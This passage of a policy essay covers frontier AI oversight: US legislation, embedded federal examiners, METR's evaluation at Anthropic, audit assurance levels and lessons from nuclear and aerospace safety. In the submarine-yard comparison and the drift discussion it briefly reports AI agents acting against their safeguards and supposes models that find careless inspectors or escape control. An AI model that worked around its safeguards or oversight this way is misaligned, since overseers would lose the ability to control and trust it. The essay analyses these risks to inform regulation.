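The study does not recommend any one of the four schemes over the others. It suggests that government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that a lighter scheme may be enough if the danger is more modest. Of the four, government-enforced standards have the greatest potential to protect against attacks by states, partly because they would cover developers that do not want to take part. Opt-in schemes have to keep their requirements mild enough to attract members, which is a serious drawback if an attacker only needs to find one poorly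 protected company.

Selling to the government may also be too weak an incentive. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to adopt commercial AI quickly, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Google reportedly spent about that much on training Gemini Ultra, so a large developer could afford to give up the government's business if the conditions were too strict.

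### American law so far

For military AI, Congress has chosen something close to authorisation for federal use. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires. The framework covers model weights and source code as well as finished systems, and must address insider threats, tampering and theft. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as CMMC and to put the requirements into its contracts. The act called for a progress update to Congress by mid-June 2026. The framework will create new duties only for developers that sell to the Pentagon, and only once the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules.

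The states have gone further on general-purpose AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks by August. California's law is already in force. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states have passed modest bills that mirror what companies already do, while more demanding bills have failed.

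Several federal proposals would add stronger enforcement. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a House bill under which a federal official would license independent verification organisations. Each very large developer would have to retain one to continuously assess whether its safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill's text, *The Frontier Act* (2026), covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

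Senate negotiators have worked on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published six principles for regulating frontier AI, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

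### Federal examiners inside AI companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* draws on defence and nuclear precedents. It starts from the premise that the Pentagon checks how a manufacturer built a weapon without waiting for a misfire, whereas outside researchers usually examine an AI developer only after something has gone wrong.

Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. They would base it on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

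A dedicated team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to buildings and models, and would review safeguards during development. The proposal confines them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability.

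Hazard levels would fill a gap in RAND's security levels, which grade protection by the type of attacker it is meant to stop but do not specify which models need it. Six months is very little time for many agencies to agree on thresholds that experts still dispute. The proposal also leaves unclear whether an examiner could halt a training run. Liability and penalties come after the harm, which may be too late if a model has escaped. A power to order shutdowns, like the NRC's, would fit the proposal's reasoning better.

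### A waiting period before AI helps to build AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that how people build AI largely determines how dangerous it is. The plan calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

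Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The wait would slow research by much less than its length suggests, because staff could keep working with the older model. Suppose the older model makes research *a* times as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it *b* times as fast. A wait of *w* days then costs the company

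delay = w × (1 − a/b)

If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 2, a 90-day wait sets the company back by about 22 days, a 60-day wait by 15 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 3.5 days. If the new model triples the speed of research, the 90-day wait sets the company back by 45 days. The rule therefore slows a developer most when the new model is a large advance, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine it.

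The main benefit of a required wait is probably the time it allows for testing. Two weeks is enough to repeat a standard set of tests, but METR needed eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The wait achieves little unless somebody uses it to look for problems and can extend it if they find one. Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a company could reach the same result through a series of small upgrades that don't trigger the rule.

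### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest an outside evaluator has come to being a resident inspector at an AI developer. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

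The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the company's internal use of AI. They also saw when each model became available to most employees, which was useful because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears about that model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance.

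METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

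Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its exercise with four developers earlier in the year, METR had reported that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it flagged.

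Access to private documents still revealed details that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its report was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models.

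In an earlier review in May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report had wrongly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

METR now has better terms for its future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes six researchers with company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The redactions in the November assessment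 were much broader than these categories allow.

METR's access resembles that of the NRC's inspectors, and Anthropic itself compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR can publish its findings but has no power to make the company fix anything.

### How deep an audit should go

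*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish quick reviews from thorough ones. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more non-public information, check more of the company's statements themselves, and examine the organisation as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 progressively rule out deception by the company, with level 4 using continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to cheat.

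Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top levels need methods that do not yet exist. METR's access in its autumn assessment was probably closer to level 2 than to level 1, but the assessment covered one question rather than the company's safety and security as a whole.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude from a level 2 audit that a developer's security is terrible. Companies may be tempted to advertise the level and leave out the auditor's conclusion.

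### Capture

Critics suspect that large developers want rules that suit them. A company with thousands of staff can handle audits that would cripple a small rival. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

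Size thresholds can address much of this problem. The House bill would require independent verification only from very large developers, and New York's law applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As a further remedy, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups proposed in a 16 September letter to the Senate that the government write the standards and make independent audits compulsory.

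Thresholds don't stop inspectors from adopting the company's point of view, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. Rotating inspectors regularly should help, as should changing who pays them. The House bill would have each developer hire its own verifier, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. A federal official would license and oversee the verifiers, but lawmakers could go further by funding the verifiers through a fee on all developers and having the official assign one to each.

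### Cost and the supply of inspectors

Inspections need not be expensive. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks, about half a year of one person's work. Even at $500,000 a year per specialist, that comes to less than 0.4% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The security measures that inspectors might demand, and any resulting delays, would cost far more. Those costs are a reason to set the requirements carefully, but not to leave compliance unchecked.

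Conflicting rules add to the expense. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must replace state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The September letter calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed. A company could reasonably ask for one incident form and one audit that every state accepts, but this does not require Congress to abolish the stronger state laws.

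Finding the inspectors will be harder than paying for the inspections. Placing six researchers at each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would require 54 people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company has left out. Developers want to hire the same people and can offer them shares. Congress has let bank regulators pay more than ordinary civil service rates, and could do the same for AI inspectors. A regulator could also begin with the two or three most capable developers. AI models can do some of the analysis, preferably models from a developer other than the one being inspected.

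### Secrecy

Inspectors who can see research secrets pose an insider risk, so they should be subject to the same vetting and need-to-know rules as staff, with government clearances where the threat is a foreign state. Nuclear inspectors have worked under such rules for decades, so the need for secrecy justifies controlling inspectors' access but not refusing it.

Government reviewers can be secretive too. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. The White House had shared an outline of its review framework with a few technology companies but had not published the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the framework. Without the criteria, outsiders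 cannot tell whether the government is blocking models because they are dangerous or because the companies that make them are unpopular.

A regulator could publish its criteria and overall results without revealing any developer's weaknesses, much as the NRC does for its mock attacks. For evidence that only an evaluator may see, such as the material Anthropic redacted, a second team with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

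## Whether organisations can keep these practices up

Outside inspectors can confirm that a practice works while they are watching. The organisation then has to keep it working for decades, mostly through years when nothing goes wrong. Since the 1980s, sociologists and political scientists have argued about whether any organisation can do this with a hazardous technology.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that systems with two particular properties will eventually have serious accidents, whatever precautions people take.

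Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely harms the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear reactor, in Perrow's view, is both complex and tightly coupled, so a small fault can spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

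Adding safeguards may not help, because they add complexity and can make people overconfident. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986. Its booster joints had a main seal and a backup, but the main seal's failure caused the backup to fail too. Belief in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

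Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was wrong to call accidents inevitable in whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He placed manufacturing among the safer industries, although oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly by how often it failed, which would make the argument circular.

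Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct a mistake. This is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, and AI developers can loosen coupling too. OpenAI did so when it removed the package server that its test runs had shared.

### Organisations that rarely fail

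In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two US aircraft carriers, all of which they called high-reliability organisations.

The carriers were the most surprising case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe crews with an average of little experience, almost all of whom left within about 40 months. They credit the safety of flight operations to several habits:

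- The most junior sailor on deck must suspend flights on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and faces no penalty for being wrong.
- Many people listen to the same radio channels and react at once to anything that departs from the routine.
- Officers and senior sailors know several jobs besides their own, and can take over in an emergency.
- Training never stops, and newcomers keep questioning how things are done.

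Before each landing on an aircraft carrier, sailors set the four engines controlling the cables that stop the aircraft. A wrong setting can tear off the aircraft's hook or let the aircraft roll into the sea. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. The rule of three puts the upper bound on that failure rate at three in a million. Experienced staff recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. The record is impressive, but it covers one well-understood task, and nobody recorded the wrong settings that sailors corrected in time.

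Reliability also depended on continued spending. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. They succeeded, but the researchers reported visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley team studied only successful organisations. Unsuccessful ones might have had the same habits, so the research cannot show that the habits caused the success. The organisations also had unusual advantages. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety seldom conflicted with their other goals. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, but may not be able to in a war. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units the team studied were parts of larger organisations and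 did not necessarily represent the whole.

The junior sailor's power to stop flights also works because stopping is almost always safe at sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come dangerously close to another aircraft taking off. AI developers are mostly in the carrier's position, since pausing a test or training run causes delay and expense but rarely hurts anyone. They could therefore let any employee pause a run. They would need more care with agents working on live systems, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave the records unusable.

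### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear weapons should have been a favourable case for the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near-accidents.

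One took place during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at neighbouring bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm system was miswired and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun. According to The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age*, somebody raced from the control tower in a car and signalled to them to stop.

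In January 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs caught fire near Greenland, and the crew bailed out. The plane crashed about seven miles from the American early-warning radar station at Thule. It had been there partly to watch the station, so that commanders could tell a broken radio link from an attack. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the station, or a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flight was meant to help prevent.

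Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Luck and quick thinking had prevented disaster in several cases where the official safeguards had failed. He also found that the organisations learned less from their mistakes than they should have, because people feared blame and because secrecy kept the details from others who needed them.

Leveson and colleagues note that the same history can instead be read as proof of how well the system withstood errors. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* similarly finds that in several bomber accidents, at least some safety systems worked and prevented a nuclear explosion. One way to decide between these readings is to look at what stopped each accident. If a lock inside a bomb stopped it, the designers deserve the credit. At Volk Field, someone had to chase the fighters in a car, which is hard to count as a success for the system.

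The high-reliability researchers replied that Sagan had invented the contest between their work and Perrow's. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, reports that La Porte saw the team's work as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed and suggested that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. Rochlin already had doubts about the name "high reliability", which sounded like a fixed standard that an organisation had met, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The team never meant its list of features as a recipe, although hospitals and companies later used it as one.

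Putting numbers on the claims resolves some of the disagreement. A system with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year has a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years. If better management cuts the annual chance to 0.1%, the 50-year chance falls to 5%. Perrow is right that both systems will eventually fail, but the high-reliability school only needs to show that better management makes a system much safer.

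### How safeguards wear away

Even an organisation that starts with good safeguards may lose them through drift, the gradual weakening of precautions under pressure to save time and money. A safeguard takes time and money every day, but its benefit appears only when something goes wrong. If dropping an inspection raises the chance of disaster from one in 1,000 a year to one in 100, a manager who drops it still has a 97% chance of getting through three years without a disaster, and a 90% chance of getting through ten. The savings are certain, and the inspection will usually seem to have been unnecessary.

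The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a closely related process in her study of the Challenger accident. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her account of how people gradually redefined abnormal events as normal. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable.

NASA repeated the mistake with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that over 22 years managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, they saw no need for pictures of the damage because they had decided, before any analysis, that it was not dangerous.

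NASA's safety oversight had weakened too. The shuttle programme had cut compulsory inspection points by more than half. Safety offices relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, a problem that government auditors had identified in 1990. In 1999, a review team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risks. Leveson and colleagues add that, before the accident, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline.

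NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". On paper, this was the same power a junior sailor has on a carrier. But the investigators found that staff with doubts struggled to be heard. A written right to stop work is therefore poor evidence that anyone feels able to use it.

The board contrasted NASA with the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which had a separation of powers. Budget cuts affected SUBSAFE relatively little, and it rarely granted waivers. The Navy also used its own accidents in training, and its nuclear propulsion programme had taught more than 5,000 staff about the Challenger accident. NASA had no comparable training for its new engineers.

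The board also admired the independent engineers who check US Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board credited the checks with reducing errors, but the two groups of rockets probably also differed in age and design, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

Well-run organisations can also become lax about safety, as SUBSAFE did in the 1980s. In February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. Crew members did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. According to the US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the crew lost its culture of reliability "in a matter of hours".

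The Columbia board used both theories, taking the high-reliability school as a guide to the culture NASA needed and Perrow's work as a warning that extra layers of protection can create new problems. As its main remedy, it proposed a structural change in which an independent technical authority, with a voice equal to the programme managers', would decide on safety requirements and waivers.

### A submarine yard and an AI developer

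Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that competition pushes frontier AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. They also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even as the industry formally complied with the rules. They fear the same could happen at AI companies that use their best models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to build the next ones.

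Drift at AI developers is hard to measure because outsiders don't know how strictly staff originally applied the rules. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a genuine alert in June 2026, they may have been following a habit formed over months or making a single bad decision. Changes to published policies are easier to track. Anyone can see, for example, that Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 protections must stop.

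The Navy's experience will transfer only as far as the two kinds of organisation are alike.

| | Submarine yard | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of design | Builds one class for decades, with modifications | Replaces its leading model within months |
| Pace of change | Can hold up a change until the evidence is complete | Changes models, prompts and tools continually |
| Knowledge of failure modes | Good, from physics, testing and past accidents | Partial, because nobody can reliably predict the effects of training |
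| Competition | Little, because few yards serve one navy, which sets the standards | Intense, between companies that mostly set their own |
| Can the product act against its safeguards? | No | Yes, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 |

The first two differences weaken any practice that relies on accumulated experience. AI developers can run more tests in a day than an aircraft carrier has landings in a year, but the results describe a model that the company will soon replace. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would also help against drift, because a company could not keep relying on a pass from an old audit.

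Poor knowledge of failure modes is a more serious problem. Carrier crews could hear departures from the routine because they knew what it should sound like. Developers often do not know which oddities in a model's behaviour matter, so they may dismiss an important one, as NASA did with foam strikes on the Space Shuttle. Even Schulman (2021), a member of the high-reliability school, accepts that uncertainty may make reliability the wrong standard in some fields, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

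Competition makes the Navy's separation of powers harder for AI companies to copy, but also more necessary. A navy can let an independent office delay a submarine because no rival shipyard will launch a better one in the meantime. An AI company that gives its safety office the same power may lose customers whenever the office delays a release. The office therefore needs a budget and a chief that product managers cannot remove, and probably rules that also bind rival companies.

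Neither Perrow nor the Berkeley team had to consider a product that learns which inspectors are careless and works against its safeguards. Drift is more dangerous with AI agents, because an agent may find a neglected safeguard long before an accident would have exposed it. Developers can partly compensate by loosening the coupling, for instance through separate environments, fewer shared services and a delay before a new model gets access to internal tools. Each of these gives people more time to notice a problem, but also slows the work somewhat.

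### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics think comparisons with nuclear technology do more harm than good. Kierans and colleagues cite Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, who objects that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Harm from AI might also build up through many small incidents, with no single disaster to prompt reform as the loss of USS Thresher did.

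Kierans and colleagues accept the objection for weapons, and compare AI with civilian nuclear power instead. They liken an AI system escaping human control to a reactor meltdown, rather than comparing arms races. This only partly answers the objection, because power stations also use a traceable material, and their operators understand meltdowns much better than anyone understands how an AI system might escape control.

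A better reply is that the practices do not depend on AI developers resembling military organisations. Requiring two approvals hinders a lone thief whether the target is a warhead, cash or model weights. Hospitals, airlines and software companies use versions of the same practices, though they do not resemble missile bases. Kierans and colleagues also cite Rismani and colleagues, who found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices uncovered hazards in machine-learning systems but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

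The reply supports adopting the practices, but not expecting the same results. A developer that copies SUBSAFE's paperwork cannot assume it will match the Navy's record of six decades without losing a certified submarine, because that record also reflects stable designs and well-understood physics. How much a company should spend also depends on how severe AI failures could be. If the worst would be no worse than those of ordinary software, logs and second approvals would still be worth having, but sealed buildings and eight independent layers of security would be very hard to justify.
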